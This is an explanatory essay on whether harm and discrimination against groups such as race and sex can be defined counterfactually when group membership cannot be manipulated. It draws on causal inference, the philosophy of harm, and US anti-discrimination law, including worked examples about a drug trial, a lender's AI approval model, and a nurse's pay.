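# Can harms to groups be defined when group membership cannot be manipulated?

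## What does it mean to say that group membership cannot be manipulated?

Definitions of harm and discrimination are often counterfactual, meaning that they compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. A court that wants to know whether an employer rejected a woman because of her sex may ask whether the same employer would have hired her if she had been a man. Computer scientists use similar comparisons to test whether automated decisions are fair. Since at least the 1980s, some statisticians have objected that such comparisons have no clear meaning because nobody can intervene to change a person's sex or race. Philosophers and legal scholars have also objected that race and sex partly consist of the traits the comparison is supposed to hold constant. If either objection is right, it is unclear what a rule against harming groups forbids, both for banks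 and for AI systems.

Both objections use terms from the study of cause and effect. These terms are easier to learn from an example that doesn't involve social groups.

### A drug and a recovery

Whether or not she takes a drug, a patient has two potential outcomes: the result she would have with it and the result she would have without it. The drug's effect on her is the difference between the two. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland wrote this as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where u is the patient, t is the treatment and c is the alternative. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers usually estimate the average effect over many patients instead.

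Average recovery rates are misleading when sicker people are more likely to take the drug. Suppose there are 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones, and doctors give the drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. The drug helps in both groups, yet 58 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 70 of the 100 untreated patients.

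A structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, makes the source of the trouble visible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give a three-equation version that fits the drug case:

- severity = f
- drug = g(severity, other causes)
- recovery = h(severity, drug, other causes)

An intervention, written do(drug = yes), replaces the second equation with a fixed value and leaves the first and third unchanged. If severity is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, the model predicts that 140 of 200 patients would recover if everyone took the drug and 110 if no one did. That is a gain of 15 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of 12.

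The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that setting the drug does not change how recovery works. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail even in medicine, for instance when patients behave differently because someone has put them on a treatment. Critics say it also fails for race and sex.

A variable is manipulable if some possible intervention could set it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that even a purely natural process can count as an intervention, provided it has the right causal history. Much of the dispute is about what "possible" means. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the do-operator simulates a physical intervention by deleting functions from a model, which can always be done on paper. So anyone can replace "drug" with "group" and write do(group = A), but that expression may not describe any possible intervention.

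### Four claims under one phrase

People who call group membership non-manipulable may have any of four things in mind, and the four fit different groups.

Saying that group membership cannot be manipulated can mean that the person cannot change it, which is roughly what American lawyers mean by an "immutable" trait. The older legal idea was that the law should protect people from penalties for what they did not choose, or for an "accident of birth", a Supreme Court phrase that Helfand discusses in *The Usual Suspect Classifications*. Clarke's *Against Immutability* (2015) describes how many courts have moved to a looser test, which also covers traits too important for anyone to be asked to give up. Religion meets only the looser test, since people convert. The strict test also fit the law poorly, because employers are allowed to select for intelligence, which some people think is innate,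 but not by religion.

Birth cohort meets the strict test, and so does race if it is defined by descent. In *But Would That Still Be Me?* (1990), the philosopher Anthony Appiah imagines an African-American woman whose surgeon removes every visible marker of her ancestry, and points out that her ancestors remain the same. For causal purposes, though, this first claim matters less than it seems to. It is sensible to ask how an adult would have fared without a childhood case of measles, even though she cannot undo it.

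**Statisticians mean that no experimenter could assign group membership.** Holland held that only things that could, "in principle", be treatments in experiments are causes, which he summarized as "no causation without manipulation". By this standard, a student's schooling can be a cause of her test score, but her race or gender cannot. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which surveys the positions, still describes the principle as excluding race and gender because no one can meaningfully assign them to an individual.

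The words "in principle" set aside cost and ethics, so this claim covers different groups from the first. Blinding half the subjects of an experiment at random would be a crime, but it is conceivable, so many disabilities are assignable. The answer for religion is nearly the opposite of what it was under the first claim, because a believer can leave a faith, but it is hard to see how an experimenter could assign sincere belief. Holland had the same difficulty with studying for an exam. An experimenter might stop a student from studying, but the claim would then be about something imposed on her rather than something she did.

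What experimenters can manipulate also changes with technology. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of blood cholesterol, on which doctors once had no way to intervene. Chance also sometimes assigns traits that no experimenter can. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats biological sex as randomised at birth, while race depends on ancestry and everything that comes with it. On that view, a simple comparison of men with women is much more like a randomised trial than a comparison of races is, even though no experimenter assigned sex.

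The sociologist Felix Elwert thinks that some of his colleagues have taken the idea of an experimenter too literally, to the point of denying that marriage or divorce can be causes. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, he sides with the view that something can be a cause if we can coherently conceive of a world in which it had gone differently, whether or not a researcher could bring that about. He is not sure that anyone can conceive of such a world for gender.

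**It cannot change while other traits stay fixed.** Year of birth equals the current year minus age, give or take a birthday, so we cannot compare two 30-year-olds today who belong to different birth cohorts. *Causal Diagrams* mentions methods that try to separate the effects of age, period and cohort, alongside sex and race, as subjects of a similar controversy. With disability, the obstacle is logical, since removing a woman's blindness necessarily changes her eyesight.

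Religion is a less strict case, because it can be varied separately from origin. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, discusses a French hiring study designed to separate the effect of being Muslim from the effect of origin. The fictitious applicants all had the same Senegalese background, and their résumés differed only in the religion they signalled. Fewer employers responded positively to the apparently Muslim applicant. However, the French public argument is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether race and sex are like religion, where separating the traits is possible but changes the question being answered, or like blindness, where it is impossible.

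**The person could not have existed without it.** This claim about identity is the strongest of the four. Appiah grants, for the sake of argument, that what makes someone the individual she is are the chromosomes she got from a particular sperm and egg. His parents could have had a girl instead, from a different sperm and egg, but she would have been somebody else, so "had Appiah been born female" describes no possible history of Appiah. The argument does not apply to gender in the sense of a social role, because the same infant could have grown up as a girl. If a person's origins are essential to them, it does apply to race defined by descent, since different ancestors would mean a different child.

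Holland did not distinguish this claim from the experimenter's one. He wrote that an attribute can change only if the unit changes and is "no longer the same unit". Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, separates the two claims. He argues that a state of affairs may be possible even if no experiment could produce it, and he also describes an experiment that would manipulate race. Thirty days after conception, scientists randomly assign embryos the biological factors that go into race, by genetic engineering, and the environmental ones, by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be monstrous and is presumably beyond present technology, but it looks coherent, and the embryos already exist when the assignment happens. Marcellesi concedes in a footnote that the experiment would fail to manipulate race if race is partly a matter of who one's biological parents are. This is a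 large concession, because many accounts of race put descent at the centre.

The claims come apart as follows across five kinds of group. Several cells depend on a definition that is itself in dispute.

| Group | Can the person change it? | Could an experimenter assign it, in principle? | Can it vary while other traits stay fixed? | Could the same person have existed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
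| Race | Not if it goes by descent | Disputed | Disputed | Not if it goes by descent and origins are essential |
| Sex | Chromosomes no, social role yes | Disputed, though chance comes close | Disputed | Not if chromosomes fix identity |
| Birth cohort | No | Only before birth, by storing embryos | Not with both age and date fixed | Rarely: a later conception makes a different child |
| Religion | Yes | Hardly, if sincere belief is required | Often, but the result may be atypical | Yes |
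| Disability | Sometimes | Often | Not the impairment itself | Usually; conditions present from conception are harder |

No row has the same answer all the way across, which is reason enough to ask anyone who says "non-manipulable" which column they mean.

### Three questions about harm

The word "harm" also needs clarifying, because harm to a group is different from harm to a person because of her membership in it. Suppose a city cancels a bus line to save money, and most of its riders belong to one religious minority. The minority is worse off, even though no official considered religion. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of her faith, she loses a flat because of her membership, but the minority as a whole may be no worse off by any measure.

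What harms a group is therefore a separate question from what harms someone because of membership. A harm to a group is a loss that some act or policy brings on it, whatever the reason. A harm because of membership is a loss that people suffer because they belong to the group or because others think they do. The bus case calls for comparing two timetables, and the landlord case for comparing two memberships. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* uses the second kind of comparison to define discrimination. On its account, a person is subject to discrimination only if an intervention on the group-membership variable, together with everything causally downstream of it, would have changed the outcome or its probability. The four claims bear directly on a definition of that sort, but it is less obvious how far they bear on the question of what harms a group.

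Some harms may be part of what group membership is. On one view, a race is a position in a social hierarchy, and people count as members partly by occupying it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) allows that, if race is a social kind that sustains stratification, its capacity to reinforce the hierarchical positions that make it up may be part of what defines it. Low standing would then be constitutive of membership, or part of what it is to be a member, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. A study could not measure the causal effect of membership on standing, because there would be no such effect.

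### A lender changes its model

All three questions arise in the case of a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 800 applicants have a long credit record and 200 have a short one, while in group B, 400 have a long record and 600 have a short one. The lender's old rule approved 70% of applicants with long records and 50% of those with short ones. The lender then switches to an AI model that approves 90% and 30%, respectively. Neither the rule nor the model uses group membership. In this example, approval benefits the applicant, which is not true of every loan.

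| | Approvals under the old rule | Approvals under the new model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 560 + 100 = 660 | 720 + 60 = 780 | +120 |
| Group B | 280 + 300 = 580 | 360 + 180 = 540 | −40 |

In each sum, the first term is the number of applicants with long records, and the second is the number with short records. The lender now makes 80 more loans in total, and B gets 40 fewer.

The drop from 580 to 540 suggests that the new model has harmed group B. Yet under both the old rule and the new model, an applicant from B with a short record has the same chance of approval as an applicant from A with a short record, so it is hard to identify anyone whom the lender refused for belonging to B. To ask how a refused applicant from B would have fared as a member of A, we first have to decide whether she would keep her short record or have the longer one that most people in A have. If a short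 record is part of belonging to B, say because banks kept B's members out for generations, it is not clear that she could keep it and still count as a member of A.

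## Why do some definitions of harm ask what would have happened to a member of another group?

Most definitions of harm do not mention groups. Philosophers argue most about the counterfactual comparative account, which Johansson and Risberg state in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*: an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. If a driver knocks a cyclist off her bike, we compare her well-being after the collision with the well-being she would have had without it. We only have to imagine away the collision. The cyclist is the same woman in both versions, born in the same year to the same parents. The account applies to groups in the same way. In the bus case, we compare the same riders under two timetables. Even Holland, who denied that race can be a cause, could accept this comparison, since a city can assign timetables.

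Some definitions count a harm only if the victim suffered it because of a trait, such as membership in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition on which an act is discriminatory if and only if it disadvantages a victim because of some trait the victim has. Imagining that the act never happened shows whether it disadvantaged the victim, but not whether the trait had anything to do with it. The usual way to find that out is to imagine the victim without the trait. A harm because of membership therefore seems to require two comparisons, one that removes the act and one that changes the group. They usually give the same result. A tenant whom a landlord turned away for her faith would have the flat if he had accepted her, and also if she had belonged to another faith. The hard cases are those where the two comparisons give different results,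 or where neither shows any harm.

### Comparing a person with herself

In *Born Free and Equal* (2013), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says, roughly, that X engages in group discrimination against Y if X treats Y worse than X treats, or would treat, another person Z, and does so because Y and Z belong to different socially salient groups, or because X thinks they do. A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life, as race and religion do but eye colour doesn't. Since X's belief is enough, an employer who fires a man because he mistakes him for a woman still discriminates by sex.

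Lippert-Rasmussen's account holds that discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. The harm counts for more if it falls on people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be, and it can build up over many small acts. This is a problem for the account, because one employer's share may be so small that the total harm would be much the same without it. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) takes a more modest view in his later book, *Wrongful Discrimination*. He still thinks that harm explains some standard cases, but finds that it explains less well what is wrong with implicit bias, algorithmic discrimination, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. He calls the prospects of any single explanation "bleak".

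None of this requires imagining Y as a member of Z's group, except perhaps to explain what "because" means. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen's revision in "Harm and Discrimination" (2018) does, because it compares Y's well-being with what it would have been if Y had lacked the group property, or if X had not believed Y to have it, so it doesn't need to compare Y with Z.

Her argument for dropping Z uses Robinson Crusoe and Friday, alone on their island. If Crusoe treats Friday badly because of his race, that looks like discrimination, even though Crusoe treats nobody better. Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that Crusoe would have treated a white castaway better. But this castaway would presumably differ from Friday in other ways too, and removing those differences leaves Friday himself, but white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which an employer with an all-female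 staff fires a woman for being a woman. If the staff included men, how he treated them would still be useful as evidence of how he would have treated her had she been a man.

Whether discrimination requires a better-treated comparator also affects what can make it wrong. If it doesn't require one, its wrongness can't lie in treating different people as unequals, as Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* That would suit a harm-based account, since Crusoe can harm Friday with nobody else around.

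Because Z already belonged to the other group, a definition that uses Z doesn't require us to imagine changing anyone's group membership. Without Z, we have to imagine Friday without his race. That is a much stranger idea, and if his ancestry is essential to who he is, no such person could exist. The clause about belief is less problematic, because Crusoe could have been wrong about Friday's race while Friday stayed exactly as he was.

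### Sasha, Elliot and Charlie

Berndt Rasmussen tests the comparison on several people, and loose versions of her cases show where it strains.

Sasha is Jewish and applies for a job in Germany in 1939. The employer rejects her for being Jewish, and because she can't find work, she leaves the country and survives the war. If he had hired her, she would have stayed, and the Nazis would probably have murdered her. On the counterfactual comparative account, the rejection therefore greatly benefited her. Comparing her with a Sasha who was not Jewish gives the verdict most people want, that she was harmed, since that Sasha would have had the job and escaped persecution. But this comparison overstates the harm, because it includes everything the Nazi state did to Jews, while this employer refused her a job. One repair counts only what the Stanford entry calls local disadvantage, a setback to one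 part of someone's life, whatever happens to her well-being overall.

Elliot's rejection is over-determined, meaning that two causes both operate and either would have been enough. Two members of a hiring committee each have a veto. One votes against Elliot because he is gay, and the other because she thinks his work is weak. He would still have no job without the homophobic vote, or if he had been straight, so he counts as unharmed on either comparison.

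A related problem arises in cases of pre-emption, where one cause operates and another would have operated in its absence. In Johansson and Risberg's example, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but if he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the counterfactual comparative account implies, absurdly, that the Joker did not harm him. Defenders of the account have tried to avoid this result by changing which alternatives count in the comparison. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that the right comparison depends on context. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, revises the account to prioritize the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises, which here would presumably include leaving Batman alone. Johansson and Risberg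 think the appeal to context threatens harm's moral importance, because the same act could then count as harmful in one conversation and harmless in another.

Changing the victim's group can actually help with pre-emption. Suppose a letting agent throws out a Muslim tenant's application, and the landlord would have done the same if he had seen it. Take away the agent's act and she still has no flat. Change her religion and both obstacles disappear. But this works only when the backup cause depends on the group too. The Stanford entry has a boss who fires a woman for being a woman, although a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for passing trade secrets to a competitor. She would have lost her job as a man as well. (The entry classes this as over-determination, but since the senior manager never acts, it is closer to pre-emption.)

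Suppose Charlie has met so much prejudice that he has stopped trying. He no longer trains, and his applications are poor. An employer throws one away unread because Charlie is black, but would have rejected it on its merits anyway. Charlie still would not have got the job if he had become white on the morning of the decision. If he had been white from birth, however, he would probably have kept up his training and may have got the job. The definition in *How I Would have been Differently Treated* implies the comparison from birth, because it changes everything causally downstream of group membership. Yet this employer had nothing to do with Charlie's training, so it seems odd to hold the employer responsible for the whole difference in outcome.

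| | Better off without the biased act? | Better off without the trait? | Treated better without the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasha | No, she would have stayed in Germany | Yes, but mostly for reasons unrelated to this employer | Yes |
| Elliot | No, the other veto remains | No, the other veto remains | Yes, by one committee member |
| Charlie | No, his application was weak | Only if the change reaches back to his training | Yes, the employer would have read his application |

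The last column is close to Berndt Rasmussen's own solution, which compares how a person is treated instead of their level of well-being. One committee member voted against Elliot for being gay and would have treated a straight Elliot better, whatever the rest of the committee did. Berndt Rasmussen counts being the object of a bad motive or attitude as a kind of harm, even if it doesn't lower anyone's well-being.

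The Stanford entry raises the obvious objection that it isn't clear this kind of harm exists, and that the proposal looks ad hoc without an independent reason to believe in it. This seems right. The verdicts improve because the comparison now measures discrimination instead of loss. That helps identify who has suffered discrimination, but harm can then no longer explain what is wrong with discrimination. The proposal also helps little with a case where Charlie gives up applying altogether, because then no employer treats him in any way.

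### Would another account of harm avoid the problem?

A temporal account of harm could replace the counterfactual comparative account, but it handles dismissals better than hiring. On a temporal account, someone suffers a harm if she is worse off than she was before. This works well enough for dismissals, but an unemployed applicant is unemployed both before and after a rejection, so the rejection would not count as a harm. Johansson and Risberg make the same objection with the example of a mother who drugs her recovering son so that he stays ill. She has plainly harmed him, even though he is no worse off than he was.

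On a non-comparative account, someone suffers a harm if she is badly off. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, adds a comparison with the past, so that a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state or if her well-being is lower than it was. Unruh distinguishes harm, a state someone is in, from harming, something people do, and defends the account only for harm. The account still fits discrimination poorly. A hospital might pass over a well-paid surgeon for promotion because she is a woman. She is not badly off, and if she shrugs off the news, she is no worse off than before. The hybrid account therefore implies that she has missed out on a benefit but suffered no harm.

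Critics of the counterfactual comparative account object that it counts failures to benefit someone as harms. If Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them, the account counts Robin as harmed. It may well be wrong about golf clubs. But jobs, loans and promotions are benefits too, and much discrimination consists in withholding them from people who have no prior claim to them. A definition that never counted withholding such benefits as a harm would be of little use for analyzing discrimination.

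Johansson and Risberg's own proposal is that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. This correctly counts the tear gas as harmful, because the gas is clearly bad for Batman. However, they don't analyze "adversely affects" any further, and they find it unclear whether Batman's keeping the golf clubs harms Robin. They consider this a merit because they think an account of harm should leave unclear cases unclear. That may be reasonable in conceptual analysis, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to decide whether turning down a loan application is harmful.

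None of these accounts mentions groups either, so adopting one changes how we measure the loss but not what "because of membership" means. To avoid imagining the victim in another group, we need a different reading of "because". The Stanford entry describes a motivational reading, on which the landlord discriminates if the tenant's faith was among his reasons for turning her away. We can state this fact about the landlord without asking what the tenant would have been like with another faith. The motivational reading has trouble with implicit bias, where the trait affects a decision without being a reason the decider would recognise. It is also hard to apply to something like the lender's model, which may not have reasons in the relevant sense.

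### The same test in court and in social science

American employment law uses the membership comparison openly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the question was whether an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so "because of" sex, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read those words as a "but-for" test, which tells a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined two employees who are alike in every way that matters to their employer, including that both are attracted to men, except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, then his sex made the difference. (The result depends on holding fixed "attracted to men" and not "attracted to the same sex", which critics of the test have not missed.)

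The Court stressed that the statute protects individuals, not groups. An employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine may treat men and women equally as groups, but he has broken the law twice. The Court drew the same lesson from a 1978 case in which an employer made women pay larger pension contributions because they live longer on average. That may have been fair to women as a class, but any particular woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. The but-for test therefore concerns harm to individuals because of their group membership, and a policy could pass or fail it regardless of whether it leaves women as a whole better or worse off.

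The test also concerns the employer's choice, not how the employee's life goes afterwards. In that respect the law already compares ways of being treated, as Berndt Rasmussen proposes, and a modern Sasha could sue even if losing the job had saved her life. Elliot would have more difficulty, because the but-for test works for several causes only if each was necessary. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, for example, both can be but-for causes of the crash. The test fails when several causes were each sufficient. Congress made room for some such cases in 1991, when it allowed employees to win by showing that a trait like sex was a "motivating factor". As the Court noted, this can sometimes bring liability even if sex was not a but-for cause.

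Social scientists have used the same comparison to measure discrimination. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a panel of the US National Research Council wrote that measuring discrimination requires asking what would have happened to a nonwhite person "if he or she had been white". The panel framed the question in terms of potential outcomes, much as Holland did for treatments, so the effect of discrimination on a black worker's earnings is the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned had she been white. The panel conceded in a footnote that statisticians would normally call this the effect of race, but it chose to treat any effect that was not negligible as a sign of discrimination.

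That question covers only part of the National Research Council panel's definition of discrimination. The definition includes both treating people differently by race in a way that disadvantages a racial group, and treating them differently by some other, inadequately justified factor that has the same result. An example of the second is an employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record, with little benefit to the business, in a place where this excludes more black applicants than white ones. One of those black applicants would still have been rejected if he had been white with the same arrest record. But we don't need to settle whether he would still have the record to see what the policy does. We can compare how many black applicants the employer hires with and without the rule, without imagining a change in anyone's race.

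On the question about being white, the panel acknowledged that researchers can't assign race. It illustrated this with *The Sneetches*, a 1961 children's book by Dr. Seuss about creatures who look down on those without stars on their bellies. In the story, machines can add and remove the stars, so anyone could see how the same Sneetch fares with and without one. But the panel pointed out that deep racial inequality could not survive in a world with such machines, because everyone in the disadvantaged group would switch. It concluded that the near-impossibility of changing one's race makes it hard to draw causal conclusions about discrimination, but is also necessary for a racial hierarchy to exist.

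## Does "no causation without manipulation" hold up?

The National Research Council panel thought race was a difficult cause to study. Holland, whose work the panel cited, thought it was not a cause at all. He and the statistician Donald Rubin once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" together, and *Causes*, a set of online notes, traces the principle itself to a paper Rubin published in 1975. The argument behind it has four premises:

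1. A treatment's causal effect on a person is the difference between two of her potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under an alternative.
2. She has a potential outcome under a treatment only if she could have received that treatment.
3. Race and sex are attributes, and she could not have received a different attribute.
4. Something is a cause only if it has a causal effect of this kind.

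If all four are true, race and sex are not causes. "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" is then only a statement of association, meaning that women did better than men. Holland also calls it meaningless to draw an arrow from an attribute to an outcome in a causal diagram.

Holland supports the third premise by arguing that each person has only one value of an attribute, a or b, so there is no second outcome to subtract from the first. But each patient also has only one value of the variable that records who took a drug. Holland distinguishes the drug on the grounds that the patient's value could have been different, so his argument depends on what "could" means.

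Holland required only that a cause could be a treatment "in principle", not in practice. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, takes the motto to imply that it is incoherent to study the effect of something humans could never influence. Taken strictly, this would mean that the Moon does not cause the tides.

Holland gave a different kind of reason in *Causation and Race* (2003). In passages that Marcellesi quotes, he wrote that attributes don't lend themselves to "plausible states of counterfactuality", and that since he is white, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. This reason concerns what we can sensibly suppose, and it would hold even if there were no experimenters. Holland shifts between this conceptual reading of "could" and the experimental one, and most replies to him succeed against only one reading.

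### Causes that nobody can set

The economist James Heckman thinks Holland conflates defining a causal effect with estimating it. In a passage Hainmueller quotes in *Causation and Manipulation II*, Heckman calls defining an effect "a purely mental act". Whether anyone can randomise the cause matters only when we estimate the effect. He is right about randomisation. But according to Hainmueller, Rubin and Holland's objection about gender concerns the mental act itself, because nobody has said which change we are supposed to imagine.

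Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-operator, gives a more ambitious reply in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. On this view, sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it.

His main example is obesity. In 2012, New York City banned restaurants from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, and a report projected that rising obesity would add $66 billion a year to American medical costs. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had already questioned whether such figures are meaningful. Someone might reach the same body mass index through diet or through exercise but have a different chance of dying in each case, so "the effect of obesity" seems to depend on how she loses the weight. They think researchers should talk about the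 effect of soda, or of something else people can change.

Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) was not meant to depend on how obesity is changed. It describes a minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. He imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of one muscle by 1% and watching what the body does. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it, but we still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Doctors likewise treat blood pressure as a cause.

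Such effects are also useful to know. If obesity had no effect on anything you cared about, you could turn down every anti-obesity drug without asking how it worked. Researchers want to know what smoking does to cancer rates, even when a government can control only advertising, because the biological effect is much the same across countries, while people's response to advertisements varies.

This seems to refute the idea that something can be a cause only if someone could set it, but it helps less with race. Pearl grants that body mass index is a crude measure and that obesity is really a collection of many factors, and he assumes that we can model their joint effect. Pressure has a definition in physics, and anatomists could presumably agree on which factors make up obesity. But people disagree about whether race includes ancestry, skin colour, upbringing, or how strangers classify you.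 Lady Nature could set any of these factors, but we would first have to specify which ones count as race.

Marcellesi disputes two of the premises directly. Against the fourth, he uses one of Holland's own examples. Holland found it hard to conceive of a pupil's achievement in primary school as a treatment, so he denied that it could affect her choice of secondary school. Marcellesi thinks it plainly does, for instance by determining which schools admit her, and concludes that some real causes have no well-defined potential outcomes. The example counts against Holland even if Marcellesi is wrong about potential outcomes. We could ask which school would have admitted her with a mark of 80 instead of 60, and that question seems clear enough. If so, achievement has potential outcomes after all, and Holland was too strict about what counts as a treatment.

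Marcellesi argues against the third premise using his distinction between what is possible and what an experiment could produce. He replaces the motto with "No causation without counterfactual states". This fits the mathematics better, because a potential outcome requires a possible state but not a possible experimenter, although someone still has to describe that state.

He also argues that we need race as a cause to explain discrimination. Imagine a society with a single employer, who pays workers from group A 30% less than workers from group B because he thinks their work is worth 30% less. The workers are identical in everything else that affects wages, including their degrees and how hard they work. It seems obvious that a worker from group A earns less because she belongs to that group, and that she would have earned more if she had belonged to group B. Greiner and Rubin would reply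 that the cause is the employer's perception of her race.

Even without that reply, the example proves less than it appears to. Marcellesi specifies the change by stipulating that the workers are alike in every other respect, so "had she been a B" means the same worker with the same degree, but in the other group. When the groups differ in schooling and wealth, as they do in any society with a history of discrimination, it is unclear whether "had she been a B" means that her schooling changes too.

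### The nurse who might have been a man

Rubin calls the counterfactual in Holland's exam sentence "hopelessly ill-defined". If the treatment is to "convert" the girl to a boy, he asks, does that mean surgery at birth, hormone injections at puberty, or cross-dressing from the age of two? The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell* reproduces the passage.

Suppose Maria is a 40-year-old nurse who earns $50,000 a year. She grew up in a town where most boys left school to work in a mine that has since closed. How much would she earn if she were a man?

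If Maria's sex had changed last year, and her training and job had stayed the same, she would earn $52,000, because the hospital pays male nurses $2,000 more. If it had changed at birth, she would have grown up as a son, gone into the mine, and lost the job when it closed, and she would earn $42,000 today. Being a woman therefore costs her $2,000 a year in the first case and gains her $8,000 a year in the second.

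Maria is the same individual in both versions, so the trouble has nothing to do with whether her identity depends on her sex. The trouble is that her potential outcome as a man is a single symbol with two values, and subtracting it from $50,000 gives no definite answer. "Maria would have earned more as a man" is neither true nor false until someone says when the change happens and what changes with it. (The Supreme Court made a choice of this sort in *Bostock*, when it kept its two imagined employees alike in everything that mattered to the employer.)

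The best case for the motto is that a causal claim is unclear unless it specifies the intervention, and this doesn't depend on being able to run experiments. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) defend roughly this argument in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, where they say that interventions in their field must be specific enough but needn't be feasible. If someone asserts that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean", readers need to know whether this means from conception, whether it means different genes, and which family would have brought them up. A mutation in the gene BRCA1 is much easier to specify. Nobody can yet prevent a child from inheriting it, but we know what it means for her not to have inherited it while her other genes and surroundings stayed the same.

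Daniel and colleagues call the dispute over whether race is a cause "a storm in a teacup" because they think the two sides are making different claims. One claim is that an exposure causes a disease, and the other is that it raises the risk by a particular amount. They would find it very strange to exclude race and sex from the first kind of claim, and they ask for care only with the second. Their position is compatible with Clark and Madelyn Glymour's 2014 commentary, *Race and sex are causes*. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, places the Glymours among those who think race is a cause in some way that doesn't depend on manipulating it.

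The truce works well for a claim like "sex affects height", because nearly any way of filling in the details would support it. It works less well for Maria's pay, because being a woman lowered her income in one version and raised it in the other. If we leave out the amount, we can still say that her sex affected her pay, but to say it harmed her, we would need to know that it lowered her pay.

But interventions on things other than race and sex can be vague too. VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, points out that "taking the pill" is ambiguous if it matters whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening. He offers a general test, building on the idea of natural laws that he and Hernán applied to race and sex in 2012. A hypothetical intervention is well-defined if, for each individual, the event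 X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single outcome, or a single distribution of outcomes.

This test doesn't depend on whether anyone could carry out the intervention. A genetic variant passes because we can imagine it being different while the rest of the universe stays the same. A town's temperature does badly because, if it had been 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in the next town might also have had to differ, and they could have differed in many ways.

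Pearl would hold those other influences fixed and change only the temperature. His rule gives a definite answer for Maria too, once we choose the variable. If we choose her sex at birth, her schooling and job change with it, and the answer is $42,000. But choosing between "sex at birth" and "sex last year" is the specifying that Rubin asked for.

VanderWeele also treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, and as relative to the outcome. Maria's salary as a man is ambiguous, but whether she would have a job has the same answer in both versions. This view makes more sense than a flat ban on attributes. However, it requires someone to check each claim separately, and the laws of nature are of little practical use in working out what would have happened to one more boy in a mining town.

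James Woodward, a philosopher who defends a manipulability theory of causation, would restate such claims instead of banning them. His supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on that theory, *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, describes three experiments that the sentence "Being female causes one to be discriminated against in hiring and/or salary" could refer to. We might change the applicant's sex and leave her qualifications alone. We might change what the employer believes about her sex. Or we might change laws and customs until biased practices disappear, and see whether the gap between men and women shrinks. Holland thought the sentence ought to mean the last of these. Woodward accepts that as one of several legitimate meanings, and expects the experiments to give different results.

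Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, is more sceptical about race. He argues that when a property can't be manipulated, causal claims about it are often unclear. Claims that race causes low income often rely on counterfactuals that nobody knows how to assess, and they also tend to violate modularity. He would rather study the particular economic and social mechanisms that put a racial group at a disadvantage. He also rejects the argument that we must treat race as a cause to make sense of discrimination. He still regards causal analysis as central to dealing with racial inequality.

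Some health researchers have similarly turned from race to racism as the cause of unequal health. This does not seem to remove the old difficulties when a study uses race as a proxy for racism, because the researcher still compares people by race and still has to say what would have been different without the racism. *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* (2025) notes that some may assume the difficulties are gone even in such studies.

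### If race is a cause, could we tell?

Tolbert recommends withholding judgment about whether race is a cause. His thesis is about what we have reason to believe, so it is compatible with either answer. He argues that withholding judgment is reasonable when a causal hypothesis has many unmeasured confounders, and that every hypothesis about the effects of race does. A confounder is usually a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, as severity did in the drug example. Tolbert uses the word more broadly, for two obstacles to estimating effects.

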